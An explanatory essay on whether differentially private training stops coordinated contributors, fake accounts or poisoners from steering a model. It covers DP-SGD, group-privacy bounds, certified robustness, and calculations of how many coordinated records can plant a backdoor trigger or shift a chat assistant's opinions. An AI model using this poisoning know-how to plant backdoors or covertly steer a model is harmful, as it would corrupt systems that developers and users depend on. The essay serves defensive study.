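# Can Models Trained with Differential Privacy Still Be Steered by Coordinated Contributors?

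## Differential privacy and the ways contributors can influence training

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that the result of a computation on personal data will be almost the same whether or not any one person's data is included. By 2020, its users included Apple, Google and the US Census Bureau (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020, *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*). DP was originally meant to stop leaks, but it also interested researchers who study attacks on training data, because if one person's data can hardly change a trained model, then one person can hardly manipulate it. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) credits private training with some resistance to tampering, because changes to a small number of samples can have only a limited effect on the model. It is less clear how well private training resists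 changes to many samples.

Suppose a company uses DP to train a chat assistant on the conversations and ratings of a million users. A thousand of them agree on a forum to give top marks to any answer that favours nuclear power and low marks to the rest. Each of them alone has almost no effect on the assistant. Can the thousand together still shift it? Does it matter if all thousand accounts belong to one person?

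### The definition

Take a randomised training procedure M and two datasets, D and D′, which are identical except that one of them holds one extra record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its original value (e ≈ 2.718), plus a small allowance δ. The probabilities come from the random noise in the procedure. With ε = 1, an outcome that has a 1% chance without your record has at most about a 2.7% chance with it, plus δ. The inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped, so it limits how far a probability can fall too.

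Smaller values mean a stronger guarantee. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a survey led by Google researchers, call the guarantee strong when ε is below one and reasonable when ε is below ten, and advise a δ smaller than one divided by the size of the dataset. Guarantees in the "reasonable" range vary widely. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, trained a language model at ε = 8, where the factor e^ε is about 2,981. A formula in Jagielski and colleagues also relates ε to how well someone who sees the finished model can guess which of two neighbouring datasets produced it. If δ is zero, they can be right at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time, which is 73% at ε = 1 and 99.97% at ε = 8. The actual accuracy may be much lower.

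The set S can be any set of models, such as "all models that reproduce this person's address", which is the privacy worry, or "all models that favour nuclear power", which is the steering worry. *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) makes the general point that an adversary's ability to do harm "(or good, for that matter)" should be essentially the same whether or not any one individual takes part.

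The same tutorial uses a parable to show what DP does not prevent. A medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and the insurance premiums of Mary, a smoker, rise. The finding and the premiums would have been the same had she stayed out of the study, so the harm comes from the conclusion and not from her participation. DP aims to rule out only harm that comes from participation. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes the goal as "learning nothing about an individual while learning useful information about a population". A private study is supposed to find the link between smoking and cancer, and it can because a great many records support it.

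### What counts as one

All of this depends on what counts as one record, which is called the unit of privacy. Whoever trains the model chooses it. In *event-level privacy*, as defined by the US standards agency NIST, the unit can be a single transaction or a single row of a table. In user-level privacy, the unit is everything one user contributed. Units can be larger still, such as all the patients of one hospital.

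How many units one person counts as depends on how the privacy unit is defined. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses about 240,000 records from the emails of Enron employees. The median sender had 2 records, the average was 13.2, and one sender had 5,049. That last sender counts as one unit if the unit is the sender, but as 5,049 if the unit is the record, and the guarantee for one unit then covers only one of their records. In the nuclear-power group, a thousand users who wrote as much as the average Enron sender would make a thousand units if the unit is the user and about 13,000 if it is the record.

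In language models, the privacy unit often does not correspond to a person. Google trained VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters, with differential privacy from the start. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), the unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The team packed short documents together and split long ones, so an essay of 10,000 tokens makes about ten units. It also drew some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. For reinforcement learning (training on scores for the model's own answers), Zhao and colleagues used one training problem with its reference answer as the unit.

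Some privacy units cover what a user contributes in a fixed period. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* records that the period is a day for Google's Community Mobility Reports, which are statistics and not a model, and a month for one LinkedIn service. Someone who contributes every day for a year counts as 365 units in the first and 12 in the second. Some data also belong to several people at once. An email has a sender and recipients, and the same secret may appear in many messages. *It's My Data Too* (2025) addresses this difficulty.

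Even a user-level guarantee usually protects each account rather than each person, which matters for the thousand accounts. A company knows account names, and some people have more than one account. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore call what a system usually delivers "user-id-level DP". In their example, a person with two accounts might have an effective ε of 2 where the system offers 1, because the guarantee weakens as more accounts act together.

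The definition above treats two datasets as neighbouring if one contains a record that the other lacks. The thousand users, however, stay in the dataset and change what they submit. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so if the guarantee is ε = 1 for adding or removing a record, the limit for a single user who swaps honest data for strategic data is roughly ε = 2, a factor of about 7.4 instead of 2.7. Some publications define neighbours by replacement, so their values of ε are not directly comparable with those based on adding or removing records.

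### One step of private training

Many algorithms can satisfy the definition. The standard one for neural networks is DP-SGD, differentially private stochastic gradient descent. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) gave it its present form. Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps. At each step the trainer computes a gradient, which lists how the error on some data would change if each parameter moved a little. The trainer then moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the error. DP-SGD changes what happens between computing the gradient and moving the parameters, so that one step goes as follows.

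1. The trainer draws a random batch, into which each record enters with the same small probability q.
2. For each record in the batch the trainer computes a separate gradient g.
3. The trainer clips each gradient to a maximum length C, the clipping bound, by replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length. With C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). A gradient of (0.3, 0.4), with length 0.5, stays as it is.
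4. The trainer adds up the clipped gradients and adds to every coordinate of the sum a random number from a bell curve with standard deviation σC. The noise multiplier σ is a setting that the trainer chooses.
5. The trainer divides the noisy sum by the batch size B and moves the parameters θ against it, by an amount that the learning rate η sets.

The last two steps fit on a line:

θ_new = θ − η · (1/B) · (sum of clipped gradients + noise)

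Clipping shortens any gradient longer than C to length C without changing its direction. Adding or removing one record then changes the sum of the gradients by at most C, and the noise is proportional to C. As Zhao and colleagues point out, the guarantee therefore depends on q, σ and the number of steps, but not on C. A larger C lets each record change the sum more, but the noise increases in the same proportion.

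Each training step adds to the privacy loss, so the trainer has to track the total. Much of Abadi and colleagues' contribution was a tighter bound on that total. With q = 1%, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, their method gives an ε of about 1.26, while the best earlier theorem gave 9.34 for the same training run. When comparing experiments from different years, a lower ε in the newer one may therefore reflect better accounting rather than more noise.

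DP-SGD protects the unit whose gradient the trainer clips, which can be a record or a user. Chua and colleagues' User-wise DP-SGD protects users by sampling them, averaging the gradients of several records from each one, and clipping that average. The Enron sender with 5,049 records then has the same maximum influence on each step as a sender with one record.

### Who adds the noise

In the central setting, the company collects the raw data and runs DP-SGD itself. Contributors have to trust the company with their records, which are the only thing they control. Privacy rules can prevent the company from catching strange submissions by looking at them. Ponomareva and colleagues note that when engineers are not allowed to inspect sensitive data, they cannot filter the data or have people label them.

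In federated learning, clients such as phones or hospitals keep their data, use it to compute a change to the model, and send that update to a server. In the usual private version, the server limits the length of each client's update, sums the updates and adds noise to the total, so the natural unit of privacy is the client. Clients have more power than contributors do in the central setting. Goldblum and colleagues consider it realistic to assume that an attacker controls the data, the labels and the update itself, which need not come from real data. Many systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that masks individual updates before they reach the server. This stops the server from inspecting a client's update, but also prevents it from checking individual updates for tampering.

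Under local differential privacy, contributors randomise their data before sending it because they do not trust the collector with the true values. In the classic example, a survey, each person tosses a coin where the collector cannot see it. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. People whose true answer is yes therefore report yes with probability 3/4, and people whose true answer is no report yes with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. No single answer reveals much, but the collector can estimate the share of true yeses in a large group by subtracting a quarter from the share of reported yeses and doubling the result.

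### Poisoning, collectives and false accounts

Data poisoning means changing training data to change the resulting model. Goldblum and colleagues describe attacks on spam filters, an early target, and on recommendation systems. In the first, an attacker sends spam full of words from ordinary business mail, so the filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts blocking legitimate messages. In the second, fake users rate products so that the system promotes a chosen item to real customers.

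A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In the basic version that Jagielski and colleagues describe, the attacker takes some training images, adds a small pattern in the corner and changes their labels to a chosen class. The trained model still classifies normal images correctly, but assigns images with the pattern to the attacker's class. The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker chose.

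Research on collectives starts from a more sympathetic situation. A collective is a group of contributors who coordinate their data to influence a model, and its ends may be good or bad. *Performative Prediction* (2023) mentions work on raising prices for drivers on ride-hailing platforms and on getting lesser-known artists heard on music services. Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2026), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, give the example of job applicants who all insert the same formatting tag in their CVs, so that an automated profiler learns to link the tag with a sought-after label such as "Python Developer". They write the training data as a mixture,

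P = α P* + (1 − α) P₀

where P₀ is the data that people would have submitted anyway, P* is what the collective submits, and α is the collective's share. The critical mass is the smallest α at which the collective reaches its goal. In the running example α is 0.1% if everyone contributes equally, and more if the thousand are unusually busy.

The CV tag works just like the pattern in the corner of the image. In both cases, a group of records carries an added feature and a chosen label, and the model learns to connect the two. A collective differs from a poisoning attack only in who is doing it and why. Experiments in one field are therefore relevant to the other, even though the two fields use very different terms.

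In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many contributors. If a thousand fake accounts submit exactly what a thousand real people would have, the training algorithm receives the same data and produces the same distribution of models. Outside the algorithm, the attacker needs money or automation to open the accounts instead of persuasion to recruit people, and a company has some chance of detecting the accounts before training begins.

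### Triggers and values

The thousand users in the opening example wanted the assistant to speak more favorably of nuclear power whenever the subject came up, however it was worded. That is a shift in the model's values, meaning the opinions, preferences and priorities it shows across ordinary inputs. The same group could instead have tried to plant a backdoor by rewarding praise for nuclear power only in conversations that contain an odd trigger phrase.

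Researchers usually test triggers on classifiers, models that sort inputs into a fixed list of labels. Solanki and colleagues use them, and Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) also study classification in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*. The choice is practical, because a classifier takes little compute to train repeatedly, and checking whether a triggered image received the chosen label takes no judgement. A shift in values is harder to score because someone has to ask the model many ordinary questions and compare its answers with those of a model trained without the coordinated data.

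Other users' data also counteracts the two goals to different degrees. Hardly any honest user will ever type the odd phrase, so almost nothing in the training set works against the backdoor. But the other 999,000 users have opinions on nuclear power too, and some of them are rating the same kinds of answers.

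## What a per-record guarantee proves about groups

The inequality that defines differential privacy compares two datasets that differ in a single record. It also implies a weaker limit for datasets that differ in k records, which researchers call group privacy. This limit holds for every private training method and every form of coordination, because the definition places no restrictions on what the records contain. But it weakens exponentially as k grows, and at ε = 1 and a typical δ, it rules out nothing once the group has thirteen members.

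### Changing one record at a time

Let D₀ be the honest dataset and D_k the dataset after k records have changed. Between them lie D₁, D₂ and so on, each one record away from the next. For any set S of models, the definition gives

Pr[M(D_k) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D_{k−1}) ∈ S] + δ

The same inequality, one step further back, limits the probability on the right. Substituting it gives

Pr[M(D_k) ∈ S] ≤ e^{2ε} · Pr[M(D_{k−2}) ∈ S] + δ(1 + e^ε)

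Each further substitution multiplies the probability by another e^ε and adds another term to the bracket. After k steps the bracket holds the geometric series 1 + e^ε + … + e^{(k−1)ε}, so

Pr[M(D_k) ∈ S] ≤ e^{kε} · Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] + δ(e^{kε} − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

*Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses group privacy in this form. A procedure that is (ε, δ)-private for one record is also private for k records, with kε replacing ε and the last term replacing δ. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the two quantities grow with k as follows.

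| Records changed (k) | Factor e^{kε} | Additive term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.00001 |
| 5 | 148 | 0.0009 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 0.13 |
| 12 | 162,755 | 0.95 |
| 13 | 442,413 | 2.57 |

Probabilities can't exceed 1, so at thirteen records the bound rules nothing out, even for models that honest training would practically never produce. For likelier outcomes, this happens with fewer records. If honest training has a 1% chance of producing a certain kind of model, four changed records can raise that chance to at most 55%. With five, the formula gives 148%, so the bound no longer limits the chance.

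A much smaller δ helps less than one might expect. VaultGemma has a δ of about 10⁻¹⁰, but because its ε is 2, its additive term also passes 1 at thirteen units. Thirteen units are about 13,000 tokens, slightly more than one long essay.

For the thousand users who want a more favorable stance on nuclear power, the factor at ε = 1 is e^{1000}, a number with 435 digits. The trainer would need ε = 0.001 to reduce it to e. If the guarantee counts additions and removals, each replacement counts as two changes, so the factor at ε = 1 is e^{2000}.

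### Coalitions in auctions

The bound is informative when ε and the group are both small, and one early use was in auction design. Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar observed in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007) that if a seller sets the price with a differentially private procedure, bidders gain little by lying about what they would pay, because one lie barely changes the probability of any price. By the same argument, k bidders who lie together can multiply their expected payoff by at most e^{kε}. With ε = 0.01, a single liar can gain at most about 1%, ten liars 11% and a hundred liars 172%.

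This is useful because many auction rules that give a single bidder no reason to lie fail as soon as two bidders collude. A private auction gives each bidder a slight incentive to lie, but that incentive grows gradually with the size of the coalition.

### A floor on the attacker's effort

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, applied the same reasoning to poisoning. A function C(θ) measures how far a trained model θ is from what the attacker wants. It might be the distance from the model's parameters to a set of target parameters, or the model's error measured against the attacker's preferred labels. Private training is random, so the attacker tries to reduce the average of C over the noise, J(D) = E[C(M(D))]. The attacker knows the whole training set and the algorithm, but not the noise it will draw, and may alter, add or delete up to k records.

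If the cost is never negative and δ is zero, the theorem is

J(poisoned) ≥ e^{−kε} · J(clean)

The proof uses the fact that the average of a non-negative cost C equals the integral of Pr[C > a] over all thresholds a ≥ 0. For each a, the models with a cost above a form a set of outcomes, so under group privacy the probability of that set can fall by a factor of at most e^{kε}. The integral, and therefore the average cost, can then fall by at most the same factor.

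Turned around, the theorem gives the least number of records with which an attacker could divide the cost by τ:

k ≥ (1/ε) ln τ

| ε | Records needed to divide the cost by 10 | Records needed to divide the cost by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | at least 24 | at least 47 |
| 1 | at least 3 | at least 5 |
| 8 | at least 1 | at least 1 |

The trainer would need an ε of about 0.0046 to raise the last column to a thousand records. The variable k is the number of privacy units, which may be records or users.

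The figures are lower bounds on the number of records an attack needs. At ε = 1, four records cannot divide the cost by 100, whatever they contain, but five may not be able to either. Suppose that an honestly trained assistant gives unfavourable answers about nuclear power half the time, and take that share as the cost. The theorem does not rule out five users reducing it to 0.3%, but nobody would expect five users out of a million to do so.

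The floor is so low because the theorem must hold for every procedure with the same ε, including those that data can barely influence and those it can easily change. A procedure that always returns the same model satisfies the definition for any ε, and even a million bad records would not change its output. At the other extreme, when an agency publishes a count with Laplace noise scaled to ε, changing k records can shift some probabilities by a factor of exactly e^{kε}. The value of ε alone does not determine where a neural network falls between these extremes. Ma and colleagues also attacked some simple private learners, and their attacks fell short of the theoretical limit. They concluded that private training seems to protect better in practice than their theorem guarantees.

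The theorem applies to both triggers and values, since the attacker can choose any cost, but it restricts them to different degrees. Ma and colleagues have a second version for costs that are never positive, which amounts to a limit on success. With k records, an attacker can multiply average success by at most e^{kε}. If an honestly trained model would obey a backdoor 0.1% of the time, an attacker who wants 50% has to multiply success by 500, which takes at least 63 records at ε = 0.1. A group that wants to raise the share of favourable answers from 50% to 75% has to multiply success by only 1.5 and halve the failures. Halving the failures is the stricter requirement, and it takes at least seven records at the same ε. At ε = 1, the minimum is seven records for the backdoor and one for the shift in opinion. The theorem therefore restricts rare and extreme outcomes most, and hardly restricts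 moderate changes to something the model already does.

With a positive δ, the protection becomes weaker in another way. When δ is zero, no finite number of records can bring the average cost to zero. When δ is positive, Ma and colleagues prove only that

J(poisoned) ≥ e^{−kε}(J(clean) + c) − c, where c = C_max · δ/(e^ε − 1)

and C_max is the largest possible cost. The right-hand side reaches zero at some finite k. With ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and a clean cost at half its maximum, it does so at twelve records. From there on, the theorem does not exclude complete success. Nearly all private training of neural networks is of this kind, because the bell-curve noise in DP-SGD always leaves a positive δ.

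### Counting the group inside DP-SGD

The group privacy bound derived above uses only ε and δ. For a specific algorithm, following the k records through training can give a tighter bound. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (Ganesh, 2024) does this for DP-SGD.

Under the generic conversion, a trainer who wants to claim δ = 10⁻⁶ for a group of k must start with a far smaller δ for one record, because the conversion multiplies it by roughly e^{kε}. A smaller δ for one record means a larger ε for one record, which increases the multiplier and requires a still smaller δ. Ganesh first applied this conversion to a common benchmark, 2,000 steps on the image collection CIFAR-10 with q = 1% and a noise multiplier of 1. Google's TensorFlow Privacy software returned an infinite ε for any group of nine or more because the required δ was too small for the program to handle. Even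 where the program worked, ε grew exponentially with the size of the group.

A group's guarantee can be computed directly from the number of its members in each batch. With nine members and q = 1%, a batch contains none of them 91% of the time, exactly one 8% of the time, and two or more about 0.3% of the time. If j members are present, they can shift the sum of clipped gradients by at most jC. The binomial distribution gives the probability of each j, so the accountant can compute exactly how well the noise hides the group in one step and then combine the steps. In Ganesh's plots, the resulting ε grows almost in proportion to k, even at values around 50.

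The bound from this calculation cannot be improved for DP-SGD in general, because Ganesh gives an example that meets it exactly. All k records have gradients of full length that point the same way at every step, and every other record's gradient is zero. The worst case for group privacy is therefore a perfectly coordinated group with no opposing gradients. The example assumes an observer who sees the model after every step, but a group that wants to steer the model cares only about the final version. Ganesh conjectures that, for neural networks, considering only the final model makes little or no difference to the guarantee.

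Growth in proportion to k is far better than exponential growth, but it still gives no useful guarantee for the thousand users. Ganesh treats k times the single-record ε as the smallest ε a group of k records can have. If one record has ε = 1, a thousand records have an ε of at least 1,000.

The trainer could instead aim for a strong guarantee for whole groups. When all k members are in a batch, they can move the sum by kC instead of C, so hiding them equally well takes k times as much noise. Sampling makes such batches rare, but the near-proportional growth of ε with k suggests that the noise still has to rise about k-fold. To keep the averaged gradient as accurate as before, the trainer then needs batches k times as large, and a dataset k times as large so that each record doesn't take part more often. By this rough calculation, protecting groups of a thousand at ε = 1 in a dataset of a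 million users would add about as much noise to each averaged gradient as protecting single users at ε = 1 in a dataset of a thousand, which is rarely enough people to train a good neural network privately.

The same calculation shows that if a company has ten times as many users, it can protect against groups ten times as large for the same loss of accuracy, but the share of users it can protect against stays the same.

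### From privacy to certified predictions

The limits so far concern averages over many possible models. A robustness certificate instead proves that up to k bad contributors cannot change a particular prediction. To compute one for a classifier, the trainer runs the private training many times on the same data, each time with fresh noise, and records the class each resulting model predicts for a test input. Suppose a share F_A of the models predicts class A, and a share F_B predicts the runner-up.

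These shares estimate probabilities over the noise, so group privacy limits how far k records can move them. If δ is zero, F_A can fall to e^{−kε}F_A at worst, and F_B can rise to e^{kε}F_B. Class A is still ahead as long as

k < (1/2ε) · ln(F_A/F_B)

If 99% of the models choose A and 1% choose the runner-up, the right-hand side is 23 at ε = 0.1, which certifies the prediction against 22 bad records, and 2.3 at ε = 1, which certifies it against two. At ε = 8 the right-hand side is 0.3, so the prediction is not certified against even one bad record. Certifying it against one would require a vote of about nine million to one.

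A low ε alone is not enough, because it takes more noise, and noisier models agree with each other less. The number of certified contributors is therefore largest at some intermediate ε. Xie and colleagues measured where that point lies in federated learning. They averaged the models' confidence in each class instead of counting votes, and allowed for δ:

K = (1/2ε) · ln[(F_A(e^ε − 1) + δ)/(F_B(e^ε − 1) + δ)]

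A prediction is safe from any number of bad contributors below K.

The experiments on user-level guarantees covered three tasks. Two of them, telling handwritten 0s from 1s (MNIST) and aeroplanes from birds (CIFAR-10), divided the data among 200 simulated users. The third, judging whether tweets were positive or negative, used 805 real Twitter accounts as the users. The best ε was about 0.63 for the digits, 0.15 for the aeroplanes and birds, and 0.22 for the tweets. On the digits, the private models were right 97% of the time without an attack, and the method certified predictions against attacks by about four of the 200 users. The loss of accuracy was small, but ordinary models make almost no mistakes on this task.

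Four users out of 200 are 2%, a much larger share than a thousand in a million, but the formula depends on ε and δ, not on the number of users. At the same ε and δ, a system with a million users would still have a certificate against four of them. Certifying against more would require a lower ε, which a larger dataset makes practical. The δ of 0.0029 in the digits experiment also limits K, which could not exceed 4.5 even if every model gave every answer with complete confidence.

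Xie and colleagues also spread the digits unevenly among the users, as in real life, where people's data differ. The models became less accurate and less confident, and the method certified them against fewer bad users.

Whether the guarantee covers single records or whole users makes a large difference. Xie and colleagues ran a second set of experiments with a record-level guarantee and only ten clients, which could be hospitals, for example. The best ε was about 0.36 for the digits and 0.65 for aeroplanes and birds. At ε of about 0.4 on the digits, record-level training certified predictions against about 12 bad images. User-level training at a similar ε certified them against about five users, who together held some 1,250 images. (Five is slightly more than the maximum of four that the paper gives elsewhere for user-level training, so these figures are approximate.) The user-level certificate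 also holds if clients send made-up updates, because the server clips every update it receives. The record-level certificate assumes that even attackers run the prescribed private training on their own devices and tamper only with their data.

Computing a certificate of this kind weakens the privacy it relies on. Xie and colleagues trained 1,000 models to estimate the averages precisely, and they point out that the ε of the separate runs adds up because every model uses the same people's data. In a smaller calculation for aeroplanes and birds, they certified predictions against four users with 80% statistical confidence at a total ε of 10.15, which corresponds to about 70 models. A company that trains and releases a single private model keeps the low ε, but the certificate covers the average of the many models the company might have trained, not the one it released.

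### An error about coordination, and its repair

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Antidote*, built certificates for central training. They used DP-SGD to train 1,000 small networks on MNIST, another 1,000 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and 500 networks on CIFAR-10, each on 10,000 of the images. For every test image, they counted the networks' votes, allowed for sampling error, and searched for the largest number of changes to the training data that could not alter the winning class. They report their settings as noise multipliers, typically 3, rather than as ε. In their best-known result, 52.21% of Fashion-MNIST test images were classified correctly with a certificate against 80 changes, compared with 27.23% for the best rival method.

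*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) shows that the theorem behind that result contains a mistake. Liu and colleagues accounted for the higher probability that a batch includes at least one member of a group of r records, which is 1 − (1 − q)^r rather than the q for a single record. But they assumed that the group could shift the sum of gradients by at most one clipping bound C. The correct maximum is rC, because all r members can be in the same batch and push in the same direction. In the corrected theorem, the effective noise multiplier is σ/r, so for 80 records a multiplier of 3 becomes 0.0375. The figure of 52.21% is therefore not a valid guarantee.

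Dividing the noise by r is safe but too pessimistic, because it treats the whole group as present whenever one member is. With Fashion-MNIST's 60,000 images and batches of 128, two or more of 80 given records land in the same batch only about 1% of the time. The 2026 paper therefore develops a more exact method, which, like Ganesh's, uses the binomial distribution of the number of group members in the batch. The method also keeps the whole curve of δ against ε instead of a single pair. With an image classifier pretrained on public images, it certified more predictions on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than the repaired older method.

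A rough calculation shows how much this kind of accounting gains. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, the noise multiplier σ is 3, each batch contains a fraction q of the data (about 128 of 50,000 images), and training takes eight passes through the data, or about 3,125 steps. According to the paper, DP-SGD at such settings behaves almost as if every record took part in every step under noise of σ/q, which here is about 1,170 times the clipping bound. A record's influence grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the noise grows only with its square root, so over the whole training r coordinated records can shift the outcome by about 0.048r standard deviations. A prediction on which 99% of the models agree is 2.33 standard deviations from the point where it would change, so neither 48 added or removed images nor 24 replaced ones can overturn it.

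The same training has an ε of about 0.15 for one record at δ = 10⁻⁵, and the generic formula would certify the same prediction against only 15 records, about a third of the number certified by counting the group directly. Forty-eight images out of 50,000 are about 0.1% of the data, the same share as the thousand users in a million. A proof against groups of that relative size is therefore feasible for a confident classifier under heavy noise.

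It would give much weaker protection on a question where the models are divided. If 55% of them choose one answer and 45% the other, the same calculation gives a certificate against two images. Many shifts in values start from a split like this, since a model that gives balanced answers about nuclear power has no large majority to protect. All the certificates described here are for classifiers with a fixed list of labels, and none covers a language model's opinions.

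### Certificates that also cover the trigger

A backdoor attack alters the training data and later adds a trigger to the input. The certificates by Xie and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues cover changes to the training data. They show that the poisoned model classifies a given input, including one with a trigger, as the clean model would, but this helps only if the clean model classifies that input correctly. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* therefore combines DP-SGD with random noise on the test image. It proves that the prediction stays the same when an attacker changes up to a given number of training records and also alters the test image by up to a given amount. A large or conspicuous trigger exceeds that amount, so the proof doesn't cover it.

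Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, extend this approach but randomise the data instead of using private training. Each model learns from a random sample of the records, with noise added to their contents and labels, and the certificate again comes from the models' vote. The method can account for four limits on an attacker: how many records they corrupt, how far they change each record's contents, how far they change its label, and how far they change the test input. If an attacker can alter each picture only slightly, the method can therefore prove more than one that only counts corrupted records.

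Contributors who write their own material are under no such restriction. A forum group can submit any text it likes and is limited only in the number of records. Rose and Oprea also assume that the attacker replaces existing records and never adds or deletes any. This assumption fits users who change what they submit, but not someone who opens new accounts.

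## Why a large group can still move a private model

Group privacy limits the effect that k records can have, but for a thousand users the limit is so high that it rules nothing out. That alone doesn't show that they would succeed. The most general reason to expect that a large group can move a private model is the purpose of private training.

### The argument from usefulness

A private method is still meant to reveal "statistical facts about the underlying population", as Dwork and Smith put it in *Differential Privacy for Statistics*, so its results have to change when those facts change.

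Suppose the company trains its assistant in one of two worlds. In the first, users' opinions on nuclear power follow a distribution P₀. In the second, a share α of users sincerely prefers favourable answers and submits data from a distribution Q, so the whole population follows (1 − α)P₀ + αQ. Let m₀ and m₁ be the correct results in the first and second worlds, for example the share of favourable answers that suits the users. If training produces a result within a of the correct one in both worlds, its two results must differ by at least |m₁ − m₀| − 2a.

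Suppose the first world contains a coordinated group of share α whose members submit what the sincere minority would have submitted, much as fake accounts copy real people. The training data then have the same distribution in both worlds, so the group moves the model as far as the sincere minority would. No training method can prevent this and stay accurate in both worlds.

Privacy does stop the argument from applying to very small groups. Suppose training succeeds in each world with probability 1 − β, and no result counts as correct in both. Changing k records then has to raise the probability of a result that is correct in the second world from at most β to at least 1 − β. With δ = 0, group privacy allows this only if

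k ≥ (1/ε) · ln((1 − β)/β)

For β = 1%, the minimum is five records at ε = 1 and 46 at ε = 0.1. At ε = 1, a private learner cannot reliably respond to a minority of four people, but it can respond to one of a thousand people.

How much the thousand users can achieve depends on their goal. Suppose the company asks its million users whether they like favourable answers and publishes the number of yeses with Laplace noise at ε = 1. Honest users are evenly split. If the thousand all answer yes instead of splitting evenly too, the expected count rises by 500, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. That is far too little noise to hide the shift, but the shift changes the share of yeses by only 0.05 percentage points. By this argument, a group's influence on a question that everyone answers is only proportional to its size.

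When the thousand contributors use a trigger phrase, almost no one else's data bear on how the model should respond to it. But the argument is weaker here, because a model can be 99.9% accurate overall and still ignore any one group that makes up 0.1% of the data. Private training may well produce such a model. Solanki and colleagues cite earlier findings that DP-SGD can reduce accuracy for minority groups. Noise that keeps the model from learning a small group's trigger phrase also keeps it from learning the unusual dialect of an equally small group of sincere users.

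Robust statistics, the study of estimates from partly corrupted data, uses the same reasoning. In its standard model, an adversary inspects the whole dataset and replaces a share η of the records with anything. Suppose the data are measurements that follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1. Two such curves whose centres lie 2.5η apart differ in only a share η of their mass, so the adversary can make data from one look like data from the other. Any estimator of the centre must then be wrong by at least 1.25η in one of the two cases. With 1% of the records corrupted, that is 0.0125 standard deviations, and collecting more data at the same rate of corruption doesn't reduce this minimum error. *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) gives estimators that are both private and robust, and their error bounds have a similar term, since the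 error is the target accuracy plus an amount roughly proportional to η.

### The arithmetic of a training step

In DP-SGD, a group's combined gradients can be much larger than the noise. If 50 of the 1,000 records in a batch belong to the group, and their gradients all have the maximum length C and point in the same direction, together they add 50C along that direction. The noise along that direction has a standard deviation of σC, so the group's contribution is 50 times the standard deviation when σ = 1 and 12.5 times when σ = 4.

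The gap between the group's push and the noise widens over many steps. If the direction stays the same, the total push after T steps is 50CT. Each step adds fresh noise that partly cancels the noise from other steps, so the standard deviation of the total noise grows only to σC√T. After 1,000 steps with σ = 1, the push is 50,000C and the noise is about 32C. The learning rate and the batch size scale the push and the noise by the same factor, so they don't affect the comparison.

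The same sum shows why the noise hides one user but not a thousand. In Abadi and colleagues' example, with 10,000 steps, q = 1% and σ = 4, one user takes part in about 100 steps and can add at most 100C in total. The total noise has a standard deviation of 400C, so that is a quarter of a standard deviation. A thousand users can add 100,000C, or 250 standard deviations.

The noise also acts in every other direction. For a network with ten million parameters, its total length in a single step is about 3,200σC, far more than the group's 50C. But almost all of it is at right angles to the group's push, so it makes the model worse overall without specifically cancelling the push. The company has to keep that damage tolerable, because the model must still learn, despite the same noise, the patterns that honest users share.

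The calculation is a best case for the group. Several things reduce the group's effect, most importantly the other 950 records. If their gradients average just 0.053C in the opposite direction, they cancel the group's 50C completely. On a disputed opinion, this opposition grows as the model moves, because each shift increases the error on honest users' data. The model therefore settles where the two sides balance, and its total shift stops growing with T. Honest users' data creates almost no such opposition to a trigger phrase.

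The group's gradients may also point in different directions. If only a fifth of each gradient's length counts towards the shared goal, 50 members contribute 10C instead of 50C. Members who write in their own words reduce their combined effect somewhat, which they could avoid by pasting identical text, but that would make them easier to spot. *Sync or Sink* (2025) derives bounds on collective action with noise and with several groups at once.

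Finally, the direction can change during training, because a record's gradient depends on the model's current state. If the group's direction changed randomly at each step, its total push would grow only with √T, as the noise does.

### How large a collective has to be

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) works out how a collective's success depends on its share of the data. The theory doesn't account for privacy, but the work that does builds on it. It covers an ideal classifier, a model with a convex error function (one with a single valley, so training always finds the bottom), and a network trained by gradient descent.

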